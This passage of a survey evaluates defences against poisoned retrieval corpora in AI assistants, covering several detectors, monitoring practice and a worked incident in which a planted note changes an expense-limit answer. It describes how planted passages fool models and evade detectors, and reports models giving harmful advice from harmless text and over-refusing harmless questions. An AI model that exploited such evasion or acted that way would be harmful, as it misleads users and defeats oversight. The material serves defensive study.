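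With the clustering and wording filters on, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The two filters took about 12 milliseconds per query. Most of the protection came from the wording filter, which spots the copied question. On Natural Questions, it lowered the rate to 4% by itself, while clustering alone lowered it only to 33%.

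Bin Munir and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who rewords the opening. The system still retrieved nearly all the planted passages, and the wording filter removed almost none of them. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 32% with the two fast filters and 15% with all three. Adding the consistency filter also raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it took another 16 to 19 seconds per query. In a smaller test, varying only the wording of the false claims didn't help the attacker. The researchers didn't test attackers who also know the clustering filter's encoder or the thresholds, and they left false-alarm rates in production to later work.

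The paper reports several results that count against its own design. Using a different encoder for the clustering made no measurable difference, and with fair settings RobustRAG and TrustRAG did about as well as TRIS. When the system retrieved only five passages, TRIS failed and attacks succeeded 85 to 93% of the time. TRIS keeps the largest cluster, which makes sense when five of fifty passages are planted but not when most of them are.

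### TRACE: words that drive the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that have a strong influence on the model in several passages at once. Their detector, TRACE, starts from a fixed opening $y$, "Yes, the answer is:", and measures how much a small change to each token's embedding $x_i$ would change the probability of that opening:

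$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

Suppose all five passages retrieved for the carol question credit John Newton. TRACE lists the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. If "Newton" appears on at least four of the five lists, it becomes a candidate. TRACE then replaces the fixed opening with "Newton" and repeats the measurement. If some word is again highly influential in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm. The recurring words often reveal the attacker's chosen answer, which helps an investigator.

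The calculation requires gradients, so only someone who runs the model can do it. Chen and colleagues tested six open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on the usual three question sets, with PoisonedRAG as the attack. TRACE detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all cases with loose thresholds, and kept false alarms below 10% with strict ones. With the balanced thresholds in the example above, it averaged 88% detection and 13% false alarms across three of the models. It took about one second per question with two models and nine seconds with another.

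TRACE can't distinguish planted passages that agree with each other from legitimate passages that agree. The researchers collected 17 sets of clean results in which at least three passages supported the right answer, and ran them through three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests. They didn't test an attacker who knew about TRACE, and they say a single planted passage is outside its scope.

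### RevPRAG: the model's internal activity

A detector can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and trains a separate classifier on them.

Training requires examples of both outcomes. The researchers attacked their own RAG system, collected activations from cases where the model gave the attacker's answer, and collected others where it received clean passages and answered correctly. A small neural network then learned to turn each set of activations into an embedding. It trained on groups of three: an anchor $a$, an example $p$ of the same kind and an example $n$ of the other kind. With $d$ as the distance between embeddings and $m$ as a fixed margin, the loss is

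$$L=\max\big(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m,\ 0\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the anchor is 0.8 from the example of its own kind and 1.0 from the example of the other kind. The loss is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.3. If training changes the distances to 0.3 and 1.5, the loss falls to zero because the difference between them is now larger than the margin. To classify a new response, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

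Across five open models and the three question sets, the check detected 97.0 to 99.9% of hijacked responses, with false-alarm rates of 0.1 to 7.0%. The 15 reported false-alarm rates average 2.0%, although the paper describes the rate as close to 1%. The check adds about two milliseconds. It doesn't depend on several passages agreeing, and with one planted passage it still detected 97 to 99% of hijacked responses on HotpotQA.

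All the clean answers were correct and all the hijacked ones were false, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers. If so, it could also flag an ordinary mistake based on an outdated document. Tan and colleagues didn't include such mistakes as a third group, and they didn't test an attacker who tries to imitate normal activations. They acknowledge that publishing their code could help such an attacker.

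RevPRAG also needs access to the model's activations. A company that uses a model through an API can't run it, though the provider could.

### RAGForensics: tracing a reported answer

RAGForensics, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, starts after a user reports a bad answer. This makes the problem easier because the defender already knows the question and the false answer. The tool needs access to the corpus, the retriever and a language model it can query, but not their parameters.

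Suppose an employee reports that the assistant gave a 90-day limit for travel expenses. RAGForensics retrieves the top five passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one would lead to the answer "90 days", whether or not that answer is true. If it flags two planted notes, it sets them aside and retrieves two lower-ranked passages to replace them, continuing until it has accepted five. The operator can remove the flagged texts and ask the original question again. If the assistant still says 90 days, the flagged texts probably weren't the cause, and the model may have learned something wrong.

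Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 50 successful hijacks for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. They also tried two attackers who knew the tool's method. One added a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer, and the other included the correct answer in the text. The tool still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

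These attacks were weaker than some that other researchers had already published. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, an overlapping team found that RAGForensics missed 79% of Phantom's texts on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA. After the operator removed everything RAGForensics had flagged, Phantom still succeeded 90% of the time on Natural Questions and 74% on HotpotQA. The team thinks instructions inside the planted texts misled the model judging them.

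Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on scores instead of a model's verdict. It measures how close each passage is to the question, how well the passage lets a small model predict the question, and how well it lets that model predict the reported answer. It puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them:

$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

The method then divides the passages into two groups by score and flags the higher-scoring group as planted. Against nine attacks, including Phantom, it missed at most 1% of planted texts and flagged at most 3% of clean ones. Each report took about two seconds on eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent. Because there is always a higher-scoring group, the method would flag some passages even when no attack caused the model's error, so an operator needs to check separately whether an attack took place.

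Both tools depend on someone noticing the bad answer. A user may report a wrong date, but is much less likely to report a one-sided answer about vegetarianism.

### One alert in a hundred

All five detectors in this table used Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Their rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked by percentage.

| Detector | Access needed | Detection | False alarms | Time | Attacker who knows the defence |
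|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG | Passages and an embedding model | 87–100% of retrieved PoisonedRAG passages | 1–10% of clean passages | 7.7 s per query in total | Tested: attack success rose to 23% |
| TRIS | Passages, an encoder and optionally a language model | Attack success cut to 3–14% | No production rate | 12 ms, or over 16 s with the consistency filter | Tested with reworded passages only |
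| TRACE | The model's gradients | 88% of attacked questions | 13% of clean questions | 1–9 s | Not tested |
| RevPRAG | The model's activations | 97–99.9% of hijacked responses | 0.1–7% of correct responses | 2 ms | Not tested |
| RAGForensics | The corpus and a reported answer | 97–100% of planted texts | 0.4–2.7% of clean texts | A few seconds per report | Tested, but failed against Phantom |

Even excellent rates can produce mostly false alerts when hijacks are rare. Assume that a detector catches 98% of hijacks, raises false alarms on 1% of clean queries, and guards a system where one query in 10,000 is hijacked. Out of a million queries:

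- 100 are hijacked, and the detector flags 98 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

The share of alerts that are real is therefore

$$\frac{98}{98+9{,}999}\approx0.0097$$

or about one in 100. In a test where half the queries are hijacked, the same detector would look superb, because 99% of its alerts would be real.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alerts to be real. With TRACE's balanced rates and the same assumed frequency of hijacks, only about one alert in 1,500 would be real. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about rare attacks and recommend TRACE as a first screen before closer checks.

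10,000 false alerts per million queries may be acceptable if an alert makes the system answer again with a slower defence, but probably not if a person has to read each one. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about half of the queries that both flagged would be real hijacks. But two detectors that both react to agreement between passages would often flag the same clean queries. RAGForensics has an advantage because it starts from reported bad answers, where hijacks should be more common than among all queries.

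An operator also can't assume that a threshold will produce its intended false-alarm rate. Kumar and Sahaym set the published detector DRS to flag 1% of clean documents, and it flagged 10%. TrustRAG's clustering step, which has no target rate, flagged 24%. If an evaluation doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the threshold in use, a reader can't do this calculation.

### When poison looks ordinary

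Perplexity filters rely on planted text looking odd, while GuardRAG and TRACE rely on unusually close agreement among planted passages. Planted passages do agree closely when PoisonedRAG uses five per question. In 900 cases covering three attacks, Jiao and colleagues found that planted passages were closer to each other than to genuine ones in 896, and that all of them fell into one cluster in 862. But those attacks planted several passages making the same claim, so the close agreement is partly a result of how the researchers built the test.

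Defences also differ in which group of passages they discard. RAGSentinel keeps the passages near the majority and drops the outliers, while GuardRAG drops the tightest relevant cluster. Each suits its own tests, since RAGSentinel's main test had one planted passage among ten and GuardRAG's had five. An operator doesn't know how many passages are planted, so either method could drop the genuine evidence and keep the planted passages.

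Fluent text defeats perplexity filters, and it can also hide other clues. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts, which were shorter than the genuine ones, to normal length with shuffled words. TrustRAG's clustering step caught all of the planted texts before the padding but missed 83% afterwards. The padding carried no meaning, so the step must have relied partly on length. Their own detector still distinguished planted texts from genuine ones well by score (AUROC 0.953), but it missed 99% of them at its original threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the misses to 32%. An attacker who knew the detector got 98% of planted documents past it, and Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend it as a defence.

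GuardRAG and TRACE rely on grouping planted passages, so a single one can escape them. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Chen and colleagues argue that planting fewer passages also weakens the attack, so attacks that escape TRACE do less harm. This argument is reasonable for PoisonedRAG, whose success rate drops sharply with one passage, but much less convincing for CorruptRAG, which needs only one. RevPRAG and RAGForensics don't need a group of planted passages, so they look better suited to single-passage attacks, but neither paper tested CorruptRAG.

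Dahal and Xiong tested an attack in which the planted passage leads to the false answer only when the model combines it with genuine evidence. RAGForensics would probably miss such a passage because it evaluates each text separately. RevPRAG records the model's state after it has processed all the text, so it might detect the combined effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Honest passages can also look suspicious. When many sites carry the same true news report, their texts are fluent, relevant and close together, like planted ones. Agreement between sources is ordinarily a reason to believe a claim, but the wording doesn't show whether the sources are independent. Xu and colleagues recommend that defences look less at whether text seems abnormal and more at where it came from, how it behaves across many queries and whether it caused the answer. RAGOrigin already measures a passage's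 influence on the answer, but a single set of results doesn't show where a text came from or how it behaves across other queries.

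## Monitoring a deployed system for changes in behaviour

To find out where a passage came from and which other answers it affected, an operator needs records made before anyone suspected an attack. A log of the model's version or a checksum of its weights won't help, because a poisoned passage changes neither. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, argues that operators should check a rebuilt index as carefully as a new model version, because either can change the answers.

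### What to record

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each document added, edited or deleted, with the time and the account responsible | Where a passage came from |
| Versions of the model, prompt and retriever | Whether something besides the corpus changed |
| Passages returned for each query, with document IDs, versions and scores | What the model read, and which other queries returned the same text |
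| The answer and its citations | Who received the false answer |
| Tool calls and other actions | What may need undoing |

*ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic RAG design has no mechanism for tracking authors, enforcing version control, detecting tampering after indexing or recording which version of a document informed an answer. Operators have to add these themselves.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), retrieval tools from Amazon, OpenAI and Google supply part of the record by returning source links, but none of the four vendors it examined offers cryptographic proof of where the text in a corpus came from. The model writes the citations itself, so they are a poor record of the text it was given. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to cite it, so a log of citations alone would have missed the email.

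A document's metadata isn't reliable. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* warns that an attacker can hide a false document inside an ordinary one, and may be able to choose the false document's title, author and creation date. The operator should therefore take the author and date from the system that received the file, which records which account uploaded it and when.

### Review on entry and versioned snapshots

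An operator can hold back new documents until a person or a program checks them. One automatic check looks for contradictions between documents. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) tested this on several versions of a corpus. Two versions had almost the same score for structural integrity, 0.82 and 0.81, but the check found conflicts only in the second. This is consistent with someone altering values in a corpus while leaving its structure intact.

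A third version scored only 0.23 for integrity, but the comparison found no conflicts in it, so a corpus may be unsound even when the comparison finds no contradictions. A planted note would also pass this check if no other document covered its subject.

Snapshots, which are dated copies of the corpus and its index, let an operator compare today's collection with an earlier one or restore the earlier one. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes attackers who add text just before a snapshot is taken, and others who make many small changes so that no single one triggers a review. Keeping only last night's copy is therefore risky. An operator who also keeps copies from several months back can see the combined effect of many small changes.

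### Alerts for documents that rank highly across queries

A *hub* is a document that appears in the results for many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner for finding them. The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each document ranks in the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks.

The scanner then measures how far each document's rate $h_i$ lies from the median. In its usual form, this score is

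$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\text{median}(h)}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}(h)}$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. Suppose ten documents appear 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 40 times. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the last document scores about 25. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation it would score only 3, because the hub itself inflates both.

A second measure is how widely a document's appearances are spread over different subjects, from near 0 if almost all come from one subject to 1 if they are spread evenly. Hubs designed to attract every kind of query averaged 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject averaged 0.06.

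In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, the scanner ranked nine of the ten planted hubs among its ten most suspicious items and all ten among its top twenty. In a collection of financial texts, its top five were the five planted hubs.

Habler and colleagues also ran the scanner on a million real MS-MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 harmless passages. Every passage scored below 10, while the hubs planted in the smaller collections had scored 13 to 17, so they suggest investigating only scores above 10. But they didn't test whether a hub planted among the million passages would also score above 10.

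Hubs aimed at one subject are harder to find. In a test with 15 harmless hubs and ten planted ones of this kind, the harmless hubs filled all ten places on the alert list. The scanner found every planted hub when the sample queries were limited to the targeted subject, but an operator who doesn't know the subject would have to scan each subject separately. The researchers haven't tested the scanner against attackers who adapt to it.

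A passage planted for a single question, like PoisonedRAG's, isn't a hub at all and appears in too few other results to stand out.

The scanner examines an index at one moment. To catch a document that suddenly ranks highly, an operator would have to compare two scans or test each document on arrival. Habler and colleagues leave this to future work. Both methods would also flag legitimate documents. For example, a notice about a company reorganisation might rank highly for questions about pay, offices and managers on the day it appears.

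### Rerunning check questions after a corpus change

An operator can also keep a fixed list of questions and ask them again whenever the corpus changes. The difficulty is that models often give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Ning's method is to ask each question at least twice with the old corpus and twice with the new one, keeping the model, prompt and retrieval settings fixed. A judge that doesn't know which corpus an answer came from decides which answers mean the same thing. The effect of the corpus is then

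$$D=\text{disagreement between corpora}-\text{disagreement between repeats}$$

Ning tried this on an unattacked system, running 400 Natural Questions queries first with one part of a large web collection and then with all seven parts. Answers disagreed 21.125% of the time between the two corpora and 10.875% of the time between repeat runs, so $D$ was 10.25 percentage points. For 40 questions, the system gave one answer both times before the change and a different answer both times after it.

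The share of answers scored as correct fell by only 1.5 points, so someone watching only the accuracy score would have noticed very little. Some answers improved while others got worse, and the scoring rule rejected all four answers for 35 of the 40 questions.

Harmless growth of the corpus can therefore change a tenth of the answers, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence of an attack. This case was extreme, though, because the expansion replaced an average of 6.8 of the eight retrieved documents, far more than a nightly update normally would. On 200 trivia questions, the same expansion produced only five stable changes. Ning recommends that people review changes with serious consequences, but hasn't tested the method on a poisoned corpus or an ordinary update.

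The choice of questions probably matters more than their number, since a general test set can miss a targeted attack. It makes sense to include questions whose answers an attacker could profit from changing, such as one about a supplier's bank details, and to get the right answers from whoever is responsible for the information. A repeated wrong answer to one of these questions is enough reason to investigate.

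When an answer changes, asking the same question without retrieval helps to locate the cause. If the answer without retrieval has changed too, the model or prompt has probably changed. If only the answer with retrieval has changed, the corpus or retriever is the more likely cause. But this comparison can't show which answer is right. In Ning's test, the system gave a stable answer without retrieval to 29 of the 40 changed questions. That answer matched only the old answer in 11 cases, only the new one in 10 and neither in 8.

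### Harmless documents can make answers less safe

A difference between a model's responses with and without retrieval can also look like evidence of poisoning when there is none. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions that the models should have refused, first without retrieval and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia retrieved for each question. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for four of the 11 models.

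| Model | No retrieval | Harmless paragraphs | At least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For 94.7% of the questions, the judges found nothing harmful in the retrieved paragraphs. Llama 3's overall rate with retrieval was therefore

$$0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%\approx9.2\%$$

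and the harmless paragraphs accounted for 82% of its unsafe responses. An operator who switched on retrieval and saw unsafe answers rise from 0.3% to 9.2% might well suspect an attack, although nobody had planted anything.

An and colleagues found two patterns in the responses they read. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own training, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

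The baseline should therefore be the same system with retrieval on and a corpus the operator has reason to trust. The number of retrieved passages should also stay the same, because even one document could change how safely a model behaved, and more documents tended to make it less safe. Operators should also measure refusals of harmless questions, because Gemma looked safe partly as a result of refusing 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text.

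### From an alert to the responsible document

Suppose the operator of a company's assistant asks it the check question "How long do staff have to claim travel expenses?" three times after each nightly update. The approved answer is 30 days. On Tuesday, the assistant answers 90 days all three times.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and retriever versions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
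| Corpus snapshot | 411 | 412 |
| Answer without retrieval | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Passages returned | Travel policy, claim form guide, newsletter | New note, travel policy, claim form guide |
| Answer with retrieval | 30 days | 90 days |

The operator first repeats the question using snapshot 411, and the answer returns to 30 days. The cause is therefore among the 240 documents that changed overnight. Only one of them, the new note, was in the passages the model received. The answer is 30 days without the note and 90 days again when the operator restores it.

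If removing the note had made no difference, there might have been several planted notes. The operator could then remove all the new passages and put them back one at a time. RAGForensics automates a similar search.

The test shows that the note changed the answer, but not that the note is false. The operator asks the finance department, which confirms that the limit is still 30 days. If the department had raised it to 90, the assistant would have been right and the approved answer out of date. The upload record shows that the note came from a contractor's account. The contractor may have planted the note, lost control of the account or uploaded an old draft by mistake, and the operator can't tell which from the retrieval logs.

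Meanwhile, the operator quarantines the note by taking it out of the index and keeping a copy as evidence. Restoring snapshot 411 would also work, but it would undo the other 239 changes. A full rollback makes more sense when the operator can't tell which documents are bad. If the false text is in a genuine document, the operator has to repair or withdraw that document.

Finally, the operator searches the logs for the note's ID. The note had reached the model with questions from 26 employees, 19 of whom got the wrong limit. The operator can now correct those answers, review any claims approved because of them, and look for summaries or memory records that repeat the 90-day limit.

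### What the published guidance recommends

The current release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) labels attack techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access and tool use. PromptRiskDB reproduces this advice. For agent memory, PromptRiskDB lists authenticating updates, checking retrieved memories before the agent acts, and having procedures for dealing with poisoned records.

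The guide to generative AI incidents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, covers detection, containment, recovery and follow-up (OWASP, 2025). It notes that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. A company should therefore decide in advance whether a false answer counts as one when nobody has broken into any system. OWASP's list of the main risks for language models also includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. Posture Check's *RAG architecture* links that entry to its own suggested controls, which are corpus review, provenance tracking and retrieval logs.

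NIST, the US standards institute, has a general guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies that guide's stages to AI and recommends switching to safe snapshots and recovering from trusted baselines. One of its general containment steps is to return to an earlier model, but this wouldn't remove a poisoned passage because the earlier model would use the same corpus. The framework has separate playbooks for poisoned retrieval, MINJA and AgentPoison. *SAFEAI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) combines NIST standards with ATLAS to help organisations choose security controls.

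The catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that retrieval can reconfigure a general-purpose model without changing its weights, and that a fairly small amount of false retrieved text can override what a model learned. Its measures include restricting which knowledge bases a system can reach, watching for unexpected uses after release, and reporting serious vulnerabilities to the model's provider. Its monitoring section contains nothing specific to a changing document collection. The catalogue deliberately describes measures without saying when to use them.

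Most of this is advice, and the tests behind it are much narrower:

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Review on entry | Automatic checks on deliberately altered corpora |
| Alerts for widely retrieved documents | Planted hubs in small collections, and a million real passages without an attack |
| Check questions, with and without retrieval | A large, harmless expansion of a corpus |
| Logs, snapshots, quarantine and rollback | Recommendations, with no measured effect on retrieval hijacks |

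No operator seems to have published a case in which these practices caught a real retrieval hijack. The closest field evidence comes from Microsoft, which reviewed links in email traffic and found attempts to poison assistants' memories, but didn't measure how the attempts affected answers.

### Privacy and storage

Logs of retrieved text can take up a lot of space. Five passages of 1,200 characters come to about 6 kilobytes, so a million queries a day would add 6 gigabytes a day. Storing only document IDs and version numbers might take 250 bytes per query, or a quarter of a gigabyte a day, but the IDs are useful only if the operator also keeps the old versions of the documents. NHIMG says that logging also requires engineering work and privacy reviews, and that there is no universal standard for how much to log.

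The logs also create a new risk because they can combine employees' questions with passages from confidential files. Anyone who can read the logs may see documents they have no permission to open. Snapshots pose a similar risk because they preserve files that someone has since deleted, perhaps for legal reasons. The operator needs to restrict access to both and set a date for erasing them. Erasing them early protects privacy, but it can destroy the evidence of an attack that takes effect months later.

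Elastic (2025) describes software that removes personal data and passwords from prompts before logging them. This is sensible, but it may also remove evidence that an investigator needs, such as the false account number in Zenity's attack on Copilot. An operator could instead replace such numbers with codes computed using a secret key. Identical numbers would get identical codes, so an investigator could find every answer containing the false number without the log storing it in readable form.

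### When the corpus is the open web

Most of these practices assume that the operator controls the corpus. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sources in a fixed collection are known in advance and that few people can write to it. When a system retrieves from the open web, nobody can review every page before it goes online or restore the web to an earlier state.

The operator of a web-searching assistant can save the text of each page the model received, not just the link, because the page may change or disappear. Someone can also buy an expired web address and replace a trusted page with new text. With saved copies, the operator can rerun an answer without a suspect page and block that page from later searches, but blocking it doesn't remove it from anyone else's results.

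Other parties each see a different part of the problem. The search company can see when a new page starts to rank for many queries, but it may not know how an assistant used it. A forum's moderators can see that several accounts are promoting the same product, but not which AI answers repeated the accounts' posts. If the searches run on the AI company's own servers, outsiders see only the finished answer and its citations.

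Companies and other outsiders can at least test public assistants with their own questions. A manufacturer might ask an assistant about its product's safety every week and save the answers and cited pages. It would need to repeat each question because it can't hold the model, the search engine or the web fixed.

Someone who owns documents can also check whether a system is using them. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) puts a hidden statistical mark in the documents and looks for it in the system's answers. The method detected the marked documents in all 30 audits, and in 29 of 30 after the researchers replaced half of the auditor's reference copies with unmarked rewrites. It never attributed an answer to the wrong collection. A publisher could use this method to learn that an assistant relies on its articles, but not to learn whether someone else's planted page had changed the answer.
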